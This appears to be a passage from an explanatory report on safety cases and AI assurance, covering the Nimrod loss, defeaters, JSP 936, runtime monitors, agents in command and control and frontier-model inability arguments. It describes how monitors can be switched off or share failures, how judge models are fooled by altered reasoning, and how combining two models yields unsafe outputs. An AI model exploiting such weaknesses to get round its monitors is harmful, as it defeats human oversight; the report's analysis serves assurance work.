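| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
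| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year, and at one leak per million hours the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to have that many. Even if the rate applied to each coupling separately and an aircraft had 500 of them, the fleet would have needed about six aircraft in the air day and night. Finding the other errors would have required visiting the aircraft and talking to its crew. But operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, did not know that the original safety case existed, and the only terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

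The work on the Nimrod safety case was poor partly because the aircraft had already flown successfully for 30 years. People widely assumed that it was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. But the record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. If a flaw destroys one aircraft in every 40 years of fleet flying, on average, the fleet still has a 47% chance of flying for 30 years without losing an aircraft to it. The Nimrod had also had all three of the dangerous features only since about 1989, so its relevant record was about 15 years long when the safety case was written. A fleet with the same flaw would have a 69% chance of flying for 15 years without such a loss.

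The project team was also short of time and supervision. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, describes how the Ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% while wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for Nimrods. In 1998, reviewers warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, but officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought such pressures partly explained the failures of the team's leaders but did not excuse them.

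### Whether the method invites such failures

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. People asked to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is and may explain away the rest. Her best-known statement of this criticism is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her as suggesting that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who wrote it, when the regulator should act as their adversary.

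The Nimrod safety case fits the criticism about confirmation bias quite well, since the engineers relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist. But Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism, and confirmation bias alone would not explain why BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open.

Peter Ladkin replied to Rae by asking why civil aviation does not suffer badly from the same bias. The American regulator authorises engineers, many of whom work for the manufacturers, to approve designs on its behalf. A contributor to another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), accepted that regulators who use safety cases might be more likely to pass unsafe systems than regulators who check specific precautions, but objected to calling this confirmation bias. According to another message in that discussion, experienced assessors approach safety cases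 and civil aviation approvals in the same way. These replies rest on personal experience and cannot show how often assessors miss something, but they do suggest that a good assessor can resist the bias. An official should therefore want to know who the assessors are and what they have rejected in the past.

Critics also complain that developers write the safety case after they have fixed the design, when they can do little except make excuses for it. In a later paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that developers write safety cases only at this stage, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. An early start was impossible for the Nimrod, which had already been flying for decades. The Ministry could still have modified the aircraft, switched off the air-conditioning pack or stopped refuelling in flight, but only if it had learned of the danger from the safety case.

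Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but bringing the work in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases". Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry that the old regime had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Among other things, he complained that authors argued that a system was safe instead of examining why its hazards might make it unsafe. A risk case for the Nimrod would have started with the ways fuel could reach the hot duct. This answers Leveson's criticism only if someone really tries to find those ways. A team that believes an aircraft is "safe anyway" could fill in a risk case as carelessly as a safety case.

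### How much evidence there is that safety cases work

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that they work as a regulatory tool. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that little is known even about what safety experts see as the benefits and difficulties of safety cases. Habli and colleagues reply that people could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost, and that nobody has answered this for most activities.

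Accident records alone could hardly show whether safety cases reduce accidents. Suppose that safety cases halve the rate of fatal accidents, from one in 100,000 flying hours to one in 200,000. If two similar fleets, one with a safety case and one without, each fly a million hours, the expected number of fatal accidents is five in the first and ten in the second. By chance, the fleet with the safety case would still have at least as many as the other about 12% of the time. Real fleets also differ in age, training and missions, and each of these could easily affect the accident rate more than a safety case does.

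MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod accident as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it so. But according to Haddon-Cave, a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. The accident is good evidence that a bad safety case can do harm, because the Nimrod's gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards. It provides little evidence of how often good ones help.

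An official should judge a safety case by whether competent people have tried to refute it and what happened when they did, and should give a system no credit merely for having one. An assessor can test the case with little effort by checking a few of its statements against the machine and the people who use it.

### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim, an argument step or an item of evidence may be wrong. For example, "The dry bay has no fire extinguisher" is a defeater because someone can check the bay. An objection like "The fire analysis seems weak" is too vague to count, because nobody could say what would answer it.

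The Nimrod case had weaknesses in its claims, argument and evidence. A crew member could have refuted the claim that the duct was hot only during engine start. The argument from "we have dealt with every hazard on our list" to "the aircraft is safe" failed because the list left out the overflow valve just in front of the bay. A mechanic with a repair log could have challenged the evidence for the leak rate.

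The developer can respond to a defeater in four ways. It can show that the defeater is mistaken, in which case the assessor should record why, so that nobody has to investigate it again. It can change the system. It can narrow the claim to uses that the defeater does not affect. Or it can leave the defeater unresolved and ask the sign-off authority to accept the doubt.

A successful defeater takes away one of the official's reasons to believe that the system is safe, but it does not prove that the system is dangerous. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* points out that systems with badly flawed safety arguments often turn out to be acceptably safe in operation. Even so, the burden of proof falls on the person who wants to release the system.

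### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have built a method around defeaters, which are doubts about an assurance case. They introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and explained how to judge the result in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They ask for positive support for the case, a search for doubts, and a record of the doubts that remain.

**Positive support** starts with whether the logic holds, which is a yes-or-no question. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to work like a proof, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. If a step needs an extra condition, such as that an aircraft has no modes besides the ones the case covers, the author has to state it as a claim and support it.

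Bloomfield and Rushby weigh evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, the same comparison used earlier to show that a maker's assurance is weak evidence. With the invented figures above, the Nimrod's 15 clean years were only about one and a half times as likely for a fleet without the flaw as for a fleet with it, so they should barely have changed anybody's mind. A close inspection of the dry bay would have been much stronger evidence, because its result would have been very different in the two fleets.

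**The search for doubts** addresses Leveson's criticism. The developer has to look for defeaters while building the case and record what became of each one. Reviewers can then see which doubts the developer considered and concentrate on the ones it missed. A case with no recorded defeaters should worry them, because the developer probably didn't look for any.

The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call an *indefeasible* justification, which people have when they have examined the doubts so thoroughly that they are sure no new information would change their decision. The idea comes from philosophy. Suppose a man looks at a clock at two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief is true and he had a reason for it, but he was right by luck. If he learned that the clock had stopped, he would lose that reason. Similarly, an official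 who approves a safe helicopter based on tests of a different helicopter is right by luck.

Taken literally, this standard cannot be met, because nobody can be sure what they have failed to think of, and a sceptic could raise doubts forever. In practice, assessors have to decide which doubts are credible, and two competent assessors may disagree. The standard is still useful because it makes assessors ask what they could learn next month that would make them regret signing, instead of whether there is enough evidence. For the Nimrod, the answer would have included the contents of the mechanics' logs.

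**Residual doubts** are the defeaters that nobody could resolve. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some will always remain, but they insist that people consciously accept them and record the decision in the case. The Nimrod's project team also accepted a hazard when it classed H73 as tolerable, but it relied on an unrealistic assessment, so nobody could have said what risk the team was accepting or why.

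Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single number can express the confidence that a case deserves, although they use probabilities for individual items of evidence and see some value in combining them. Suppose two cases each rest on ten independent claims and have a combined score of about 90%. In one, every claim has 99% support. In the other, nine claims are certain, and the tenth, that loaders walk round the vehicle before it moves, has 90% support. The scores are the same, but in the second case an official could remove nearly all of the doubt by sending somebody to watch the loaders. A hazard that the author never thought of would not lower the score. The Nimrod case might even have scored better if BAE Systems had deleted the hazards it left open.

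### Attacking the supply-vehicle case

The uncrewed supply vehicle described earlier suits this method because parts of its case look finished. The developer claims no more than 10 strikes per 100,000 hours in daylight at speeds below 20 km/h, and the hazards in the case already account for nine. The developer has admitted some gaps, such as fog and careless loaders. The five defeaters below challenge other parts. As before, all the numbers are invented.

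The test road was flat, but 300 m of the base road runs down an 8% slope. The speed limiter cuts the motor at 18 km/h. On that slope, a vehicle without power would gain about 2 km/h every second, so it would pass 20 km/h about a second after the motor cut out. The limiter passed 900 bench trials, and more of them would not expose this problem, because the limiter works as designed. Stopping from 20 km/h would also take about 6.4 m on the slope instead of 5.5 m. The developer could answer this defeater by making the limiter apply the brakes as well and repeating the brake tests on a hill. Otherwise, the claim can cover only the other 2.7 km of the road.

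Next, the developer wants to install software release 1.5, which recognises people better. The limiter and the stop system have not changed, so most of the evidence for them still applies, but the 1,000 clean test hours were run on release 1.4. If release 1.5 has run for 200 clean hours, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 15 mistakes per 1,000 hours, five times the old figure. The allowance for avoidable strikes rises from 3 to 15 per 100,000 hours, and the allowance for speeding rises from 1 to 5. The total becomes 25, so the claim weakens from one strike in 10,000 hours to one in 4,000.

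The developer could also replay recordings of the old drives through the new software and compare its decisions with the old software's. This would reveal some new mistakes cheaply, but it could not show what would have happened after a different decision. Release 1.5 may also make its mistakes in different situations from release 1.4, and the stop system might handle those situations less well, so the track runs would need to cover them. Until they do, the simplest option is to keep release 1.4.

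The third defeater is that the limiter may not be independent. The developer analysed the stop system's wiring for shared parts, but not the limiter's. Suppose the limiter and the driving software both take their speed from one wheel sensor, and a worn sensor reports half the true speed. At 30 km/h, both would register 15. The software would not slow the vehicle, the limiter would not cut the motor, and the recorder would log a normal drive. The bench trials could not have found this, because the testers gave the limiter correct speeds.

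The developer's own rule counts every speeding event as a strike, so if the sensor fails this way once in 5,000 hours, it causes 20 dangerous events per 100,000 hours, twice the whole allowance. At that rate, there was an 82% chance that no such failure would happen in 1,000 test hours. Narrowing the claim does not help, because without a trustworthy speed reading the developer cannot promise that the vehicle stays below 20 km/h anywhere. The developer has to change the design, for example by giving the limiter its own sensor on another axle and stopping the vehicle when the two sensors disagree. The testers should then feed one sensor a false reading to check that the vehicle stops.

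The claim covers only daylight, and a light sensor stopped the vehicle in all 300 trials at dusk. But the test track was unlit, and the barracks has floodlights, which may make the sensor register daylight well after sunset. Suppose this happens for 5% of the vehicle's hours, and its software makes mistakes ten times as often during them. The mistake rate then rises from 3 to 4.35 per 1,000 hours. Since the stop system's laser works equally well in the dark, avoidable strikes rise in the same proportion, from 3 to 4.35 per 100,000 hours, and the total reaches 10.35, just over the limit. The developer could repeat the trials under floodlights. It could instead add a timer that locks the vehicle from an hour before sunset until an hour after sunrise, but the last delivery on a British base in December would then have to finish by about three in the afternoon, so the commander may prefer to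 pay for the trials.

The last defeater is that the list of hazards may be incomplete. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* warns that a system with a fairly low risk on its own may create new hazards when engineers install it next to another, as happened in the Nimrod's dry bay. An assessor who walked round a loaded supply vehicle might notice a bundle of pipes sticking out a metre to one side. The driving software and the stop system both allow for the width of the vehicle but not of its load, so they would let it pass close enough to a soldier for the pipes to hit him. All the test loads had been standard crates. A frame that prevents anyone from loading wider cargo would be a cheap way to answer this defeater.

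If the developer fits the new speed sensor and the loading frame but does none of the other work, the claim becomes:

> The vehicle, in build standard 3 with software release 1.4, will strike a person less than once in 10,000 hours. The claim covers the 2.7 km stretch of the supply road that excludes the steep slope, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, with loads no wider than the vehicle.

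The developer's modifications changed the build standard, so somebody must also check that the new parts have not introduced faults. The gaps the developer had already admitted remain too. Some may become residual doubts, but an official should not accept one just because the situation is rare. If fog covers only 1% of operating hours but makes a strike 100 times as likely, it almost exactly doubles the overall strike rate. If nobody can test the vehicle in fog before the release, the official could either forbid its use in fog or record who accepted the higher risk and on what estimate.

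### Language models as reviewers

Finding defeaters takes time and imagination, and few organisations have enough good assessors, so researchers have tried using language models. *CoDefeater* (2024) reports an early experiment in which researchers gave a model claims from the assurance cases of two systems and compared the defeaters it suggested with those that people had already identified. The model found some of the known defeaters and suggested new ones that the researchers considered feasible.

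*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested how well language models review assurance cases. The researchers turned established review criteria into formal rules, included the rules in the models' instructions, and compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the models reviewed the cases relatively well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

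Companies have since released much more capable models, which would probably do better on the same tests. But neither experiment shows that a model would have caught a fatal error, and even a better model would be limited because many defeaters are not in the document. A model that read only the Nimrod safety case could not have known that the dry bay had no fire extinguisher, though it might well have asked for a photograph of one, which QinetiQ did not do. Counting the hazards still marked "Open" would not have needed a language model, but a model that also had the maintenance records could have compared the leak rates.

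A more convincing test would use cases for real systems in which investigators later found the fatal flaw, and it would also count false alarms. A model that lists 500 possible defeaters will probably include the important one, but an assessor who spends half an hour on each would need more than six weeks to check them all. Assessors might skip most of them or start to assume that the model is always wrong. The test cases would also have to be absent from the model's training data. Any recent model's training data probably includes accounts of the Nimrod's hot duct, so the model would find that flaw by recall instead of analysis.

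Developers can also use the same models to write assurance cases. If one model writes the argument and a copy of that model reviews it, the copy is likely to miss the same problems, much as separate teams of programmers made the same mistakes when they worked from one specification. A reviewer based on a different model would help somewhat, but a mechanic who has worked on the vehicle would help more because he knows things that nobody has written down.

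## What changes when the system contains machine learning

The uncrewed supply vehicle has to recognise people, and no programmer can write rules that pick out a person in every pose, uniform and kind of light. Developers usually build such a function by *machine learning*. They collect examples, such as thousands of photographs with the people marked, and a training program adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model, often millions of them, until the model's answers match the marks. The trained model is called a *learned component*.

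The main British policy on machine-learning components is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It says AI's key strength is handling inputs that are too many and too complex for traditional software, and warns that AI can also be unpredictable and opaque. An assurance case for a learned component still needs claims, arguments and evidence. But engineers don't have a detailed design to check the component against or a way to work out which inputs it will treat alike, as they do with ordinary software.

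### The missing low-level requirements

JSP 936 describes the usual chain of evidence for software. Engineers derive high-level software requirements, which state what the software must do, from the requirements for the whole system. From these they derive low-level requirements, which state how the software will do it. Programmers then write the code and testers check it. A reviewer can follow this chain in either direction.

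One high-level requirement for the helicopter's altimeter was that the display go blank within a second if the altimeter could not measure the height. A low-level requirement might be to take five readings a second and blank the display after four bad ones in a row, which takes 0.8 seconds. If the programmer types 40 instead of 4, a reviewer who compares the code with the low-level requirement will see the mistake, even if no tester disconnects the antenna. The reviewer can also pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves.

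Suppose the supply vehicle has a high-level requirement to detect any person in its path within 20 m. Nobody writes the lower-level requirements, because nobody can specify exactly how to detect a person. Instead, the training program sets the model's parameters directly from the photographs. A reviewer cannot find the parameters that detect crouching soldiers, or say what any particular parameter is for. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that traceability is often lost in both directions at this point, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software meets the system's requirements.

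Projects must instead demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The data therefore fills much of the role of the low-level requirements, and the Ministry wants it to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the supply vehicle, the photographs should show roads like the one on the base, in fog and low sun as well as clear weather. They should include enough crouching people for the model to learn to recognise them, and come from the same kind of camera as the vehicle's. A gap in the data is like a missing requirement but harder to spot. For example, if nobody photographed soldiers carrying a stretcher, reading the code will not reveal the omission.

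Balancing the data also changes what a test score means. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of upright people and 5% of crouching people. One person in 1,000 is crouching on the road, but one in ten is crouching in the developer's balanced data. The detector then misses 0.59% of the people in the data and about 0.105% of those on the road. An official worried about soldiers who crouch needs the 5% figure, which neither overall rate shows.

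The Ministry also requires separate data sets for training the model, for deciding when it has trained enough, and for verification by an independent team. Otherwise the model may score well because it has memorised the data. For example, if a developer films one drive at 25 frames a second and divides the frames at random among the three sets, nearly every verification frame will be almost identical to a training frame, and the score will be much better than the vehicle would achieve on a new drive. Where possible, projects should collect the verification data separately.

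### What happens between the tests

Testers cannot try every input, so they group inputs they expect a program to treat alike and test a few from each group, especially at the edges. If the altimeter accepts readings from 0 to 1,500 m, they might try −1, 0, 1,500 and 1,501 m. This method can miss faults even in ordinary software, but there testers can read the code and the low-level requirements to find where the program changes its behaviour.

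Nobody has written such boundaries down for a learned component. Testers have to group its inputs by what a person would notice, such as "standing soldier, rain", but the UK Ministry of Defence warns that AI can rely on different features of the data than a human does. Two photographs that look the same to a tester may therefore lie on opposite sides of an unknown boundary. Testers also cannot search for all the boundaries, because there are too many possible inputs. The number of possible greyscale images just 100 pixels square, with 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's exhaustive test, described earlier, had 134 million inputs, a nine-digit number.

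Statistical testing still works, because the 3/n rule doesn't depend on how the program was written. If the detector finds 3,000 people in a row under the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. That rate is an average over those conditions, so it is very weak evidence about how the detector will handle an image an enemy has designed to fool it, such as a pattern printed on a jacket. JSP 936 requires projects to analyse such attacks separately.

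For ordinary software, a proof or a careful review against the design can justify some confidence about inputs that nobody tried. The developer of a learned component lacks most of this evidence, so an official should be suspicious if the developer claims a much lower failure rate than the number of tests supports.

### A simple monitor around a learned controller

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice to the organisations the authority regulates, covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The regulator treats AI like any other way of developing a system, so the applicant must provide enough evidence, of the right type, to assure the result to the required level. It accepts that nobody can test an AI component in all foreseeable conditions, and adds that testing is no substitute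 for proper development assurance. Applicants should therefore acknowledge that the component may behave abnormally and mitigate the consequences.

The regulator says it cannot currently prescribe how to resolve the differences between AI and traditional software "without architectural mitigation". Architectural mitigation means arranging the system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the learned part. One method in the notice is a safety monitor, developed with traditional techniques, that limits what the whole system can do.

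Suppose a learned controller flies an uncrewed cargo aircraft low over hills, and the aircraft must stay at least 50 m above the ground. The controller chooses the route, the speed and the height. A separate computer measures the height *h* in metres, and the speed *v* at which that height is shrinking in metres per second. It can disconnect the controller and pull the aircraft up. If the monitor takes half a second to act and the aircraft can then slow its descent by 2 m/s every second, the aircraft loses 0.5*v* metres before the monitor acts and *v*²/4 metres while it levels out. The monitor must therefore step in when:

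> h − 50 ≤ 0.5v + v²/4

If the aircraft is descending at 10 m/s, the right-hand side is 30, so the monitor acts at 80 m. At 4 m/s it acts at 56 m. This rule takes a few lines of code, and it has all the low-level requirements that the controller lacks. Engineers can prove that the aircraft stays above 50 m whatever the controller commands, provided a few assumptions hold. For example, the height reading must be right, the descent must not steepen during the half-second delay, and the ground must not rise abruptly. Each assumption becomes a claim in the assurance case.

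The monitor can also greatly reduce the testing needed. If the controller flies for 1,000 hours without demanding a dangerous descent, the testers can claim fewer than 3 such demands per 1,000 hours. If the monitor then passes 3,000 one-minute bench trials, which take 50 hours, they can claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two bounds gives fewer than 3 unsafe descents per million hours. Without the monitor, the same claim would require a million failure-free hours, or about 114 years of flying. As with the supply vehicle, the multiplication is valid only if the monitor and the controller do not tend to fail together, as they might if they shared an altimeter.

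A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can state simply and measure without the learned component, such as limits on height, speed and position. It cannot check whether the vehicle ahead is a tank or an ambulance, because telling them apart would require the same kind of learned recognition that the monitor is supposed to check. A monitor on a weapon could stop it from firing outside a marked area, after a set time or more than twice. This would limit the number of people a mistake could kill, but the choice of target inside the area would still depend on the learned component.

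Limits can also be a disadvantage in war. An aircraft that cannot fly below 50 m may be easier for enemy radar to find, so a squadron may want to switch the monitor off. An official who approved the aircraft because of its monitor should find out who can switch it off, because the safety claim would no longer hold without it.

The Military Aviation Authority also recommends that early applicants train a model on large, high-quality datasets and then leave it fixed. A system that keeps adjusting itself in flight would bring "significant certification challenges" if it performed a safety-related function. For uncrewed aircraft, the regulator suggests that such systems may need a safety net, a manual override or a kill switch. A kill switch depends on somebody noticing the fault, and if that takes five seconds, an aircraft flying at 40 m/s travels 200 m before the operator can respond.

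### What JSP 936 requires of a project

JSP 936 applies to AI in all British defence projects, from weapons to personnel software, though it leaves out low-risk office tools. Among other things, a project must:

- define the conditions in which the AI will work, and constrain the system's behaviour in place, time or function so that people can better quantify the risk;
- set performance targets and show that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure;
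- analyse the hazards that the AI introduces, including faults in its data;
- test across all the stated conditions, including their edges, and demonstrate safe behaviour when an input falls outside them;
- after an update, test the old behaviour as well as the new, because retraining can make a model lose abilities it had;
- monitor the AI's performance and surroundings in service, and withdraw the system if it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

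Where the AI risk is major or higher, the project should also record why it chose AI over existing technology. If assurance problems present too much risk, the project must not use AI.

Each use of AI receives a risk rating, which determines who must approve it. Critical and severe risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry's top officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies such as the Investments Approvals Committee, and moderate and minor ones to the part of the Ministry that runs the project. The rating reflects residual risk, which assumes that the safeguards are in place and working as intended. A team that overestimates its monitor could therefore rate its project as moderate and avoid review by the senior officials who might have questioned the monitor. It would be safer for those officials to see the rating without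 safeguards as well.

Where AI replaces human judgment, the Ministry allows a project to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This is reasonable, but the project must know the old risk, so someone must have counted the human errors. Suppose human planners send one convoy in 200 down a road it cannot use. Testers would need about 600 convoys in a row without such an error to show, at 95% confidence, that the software does no worse.

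The Ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. Some support is now in place. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) says that each of the Ministry's component organisations has nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, and a list of *Supporting Resources* on a military ethics website includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk.

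*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, examines what makes the JSP 936 directive hard to apply. According to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, from the news aggregator PulseAugur, the report sorts the difficulties into eight areas, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethics. It concludes that the directive is a foundation for governance, but that applying it will take better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Its findings come from interpreting the directive's requirements, so it identifies where projects are likely to struggle but cannot show how often they have.

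The directive requires confidence in the AI to be "commensurate" with the reliance placed on it, but the Ministry declines to provide a scale for judging how much evidence is adequate. One team might decide that 300 failure-free test hours are enough and another that it needs 30,000, and both could claim to comply.

The rule that projects must monitor AI "at an appropriate rate" is similarly open-ended. Suppose a detector's miss rate doubles, from one person in 1,000 to one in 500. A team that checks 1,000 encounters a month should expect one miss a month before the change and two after it, a difference it could easily put down to chance. Over ten months, or 10,000 encounters, it would expect 10 misses at the old rate and 20 at the new one. An alarm set at 16 misses would catch the change about 84% of the time and sound falsely about 5% of the time. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement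 for the AI Era* warns that a system which tested well can fail six months into service, and finds that the directive's monitoring duties have not yet been translated into concrete terms.

### AI agents in command and control

An *AI agent* is a model, often a language model, that developers connect to tools and memory and run in a loop so it can pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence existing tests can justify in such systems in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*.

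They took 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They then worked out what each practice presupposes about the system under test. This gave them eight assumptions in four clusters, all of which agents weaken:

| Cluster | What the test methods assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide its behaviour into classes and sample each one | Puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
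| Specifiability | Testers know in advance what inputs it will receive | Chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | Its connections to other systems are fixed | Gains tools and further agents after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from one stable process | Carries early variations forward, and may remember earlier trials |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Changes with its memory, under the same version number |
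| Stability | Its objective stays the same | Reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts that testers checked separately remain a good guide to the whole | Exchanges free text with other agents, which interpret it |
| Supervisability | A person understands it and has time to step in | Acts quickly and opaquely, often through several agents |

In one scenario, an agent in a naval task group combines radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports into a single picture of the surrounding sea. It decides where the picture has gaps and which platforms to query to fill them. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the current picture.

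Suppose that on Monday the agent detects a slow vessel, infers that it is a fishing boat and stores this in its memory. The agent passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which. By Thursday several officers have accepted that the vessel is a fishing boat, the agent has stopped querying that part of the sea, and nobody knows that the label began as a guess. The software version has not changed since it passed its tests, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again. The navy could keep the agent identical to the tested one by freezing its memory, but then the agent could not do the job the navy bought it for.

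In this example, the claim could be clear, for instance that the agent places ships correctly 99% of the time, and the tests could have been run honestly and thoroughly. The argument would still be flawed because it assumed that the agent on watch was the same as the agent tested. This is why Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part. Running a thousand more trials with an empty memory would not fix it, because they would not show how the agent behaves with four days of memory.

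Memory can also invalidate the statistics. Suppose testers run 300 trials over ten sessions without a failure, and the agent keeps its memory throughout each session. If the trials were independent, the testers could claim a failure rate below about 1%. But if what the agent learns early in a session determines how it behaves for the rest, the test is closer to ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%.

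Systems with several agents or models can also be unsafe even when each part is safe separately. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of a malicious user's requests, but the user obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining them. Retesting each model separately would not have exposed this.

The evidence is not always as sound as in the naval example. Richard and colleagues report that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers also use language models to judge recordings of what an agent did. In one study, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. The weak argument is the most general problem, but a buyer should not assume that the evidence behind it is good.

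#### The claims that survive

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is safe for command and control". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods for testing them mature, and four of these claims would suit the ship.

A safety claim can be limited to a stated mission. For example, the navy might trust the agent only to advise on surface vessels, in one sea area and in peacetime. Developers of automated cars already define the roads, weather and speeds their cars can handle. War is harder to describe in advance because the enemy will try to create conditions the description left out.

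Testers can assess the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. An agent might give the right position for a ship after querying the wrong sensor, and a tester who checked only the position would mark it correct. Judging every step takes much more work, and it is often unclear which steps were acceptable when several would have worked.

Developers can also put hard rules between the agent and its tools. A small program checks each action the agent requests and blocks any that breaks a rule. For example, it could refuse any request that would make a submarine transmit, and so reveal its position, unless an officer has authorised it. Like the aircraft's height monitor, the checker can only enforce rules that a programmer can write. A programmer can't write a rule that requires the agent to understand the commander's intentions.

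Testers can measure how much the agent's behaviour varies when they repeat one task with the same version, tools and starting memory, and then claim that the variation stays within stated limits. If the navy also keeps a frozen copy of the tested agent, it can give the copy and the agent on watch some of the same live inputs to see how far the agent on watch has drifted.

Some of this evidence can come only from service, so officials have to keep deciding whether to use an agent. Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which evidence expires and making a named owner responsible for the remaining doubts. For example, the navy might rule that the tests cover an agent with up to 48 hours of memory, after which the crew must reset it. An American defence framework, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), similarly organises its evidence around explicit claims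 and makes maintaining assurance a separate phase.

Richard and colleagues studied only public documents, so secret programmes may have solved some of these problems. They ran no experiments and mostly inferred the effects on test methods from the properties of agents. They also left open whether tests can show that a person can supervise an agent. This is a large gap because developers who cannot support a claim about the agent itself will often rely instead on the officer who approves the agent's suggestions.

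### Safety cases for frontier models

*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those companies use to build agents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases from aviation or nuclear power fit them badly. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Evaluators often have no correct answer to check a model's output against, so they compare it with people or older systems that nobody ever certified. Many users also depend on a supplier who may change the model without notice, so the model they assured may not be the one they are using.

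Lee and colleagues sort the arguments in AI safety cases into five types, which a developer can combine. Suppose the claim is that a model will not help anyone attack a hospital's computers. A demonstrative argument might rest on tests in which the model gave no useful help. A comparative argument might be that it helps no more than tools already available to attackers. For a causal argument, the developer would explain why the model cannot or will not help. For a risk-based one, the developer would estimate the likely harm and compare it with a limit. A normative argument might be that the developer has met an accepted standard.

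They also describe a kind of argument that other researchers have introduced specifically for frontier models, the *inability argument*. For the hospital, it might go as follows:

1. To help with such an attack, the model would have to be able to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer network.
2. The model cannot do this, even when skilled testers try hard to make it.
3. Therefore the model will not help with such an attack.

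Ordinary engineering uses the same reasoning. British rules exempt the smallest drones from needing an operational safety case, presumably because such drones are too light to do much damage. That would no longer be true of a drone carrying an explosive.

An inability argument starts from the premise that a model cannot cause a given harm if it cannot do a certain task. This is much more plausible than the premise that good performance rules out unacceptable harm, which the argument that a system is too capable to fail relies on. It can still be wrong if there is an easier route to the harm, such as writing a convincing email that tricks a nurse into giving away a password. But an assessor can look for other routes, and testers can try to refute the second premise, that the model cannot do the task.

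Showing that a model cannot do something takes many failed attempts. If a model tries to break into a practice network 20 times and fails every time, the same calculation as for failure-free testing shows, with 95% confidence, only that it succeeds less than about 14% of the time. At a 14% success rate, an attacker who could use the model 50 times would almost certainly get in. To claim with the same confidence that 50 attempts would give the attacker less than a 5% chance of getting in, testers would need to see about 2,900 failures in a row. They could instead test an easier task that any attack would require. If the model fails at that too, the developer has a safety margin.

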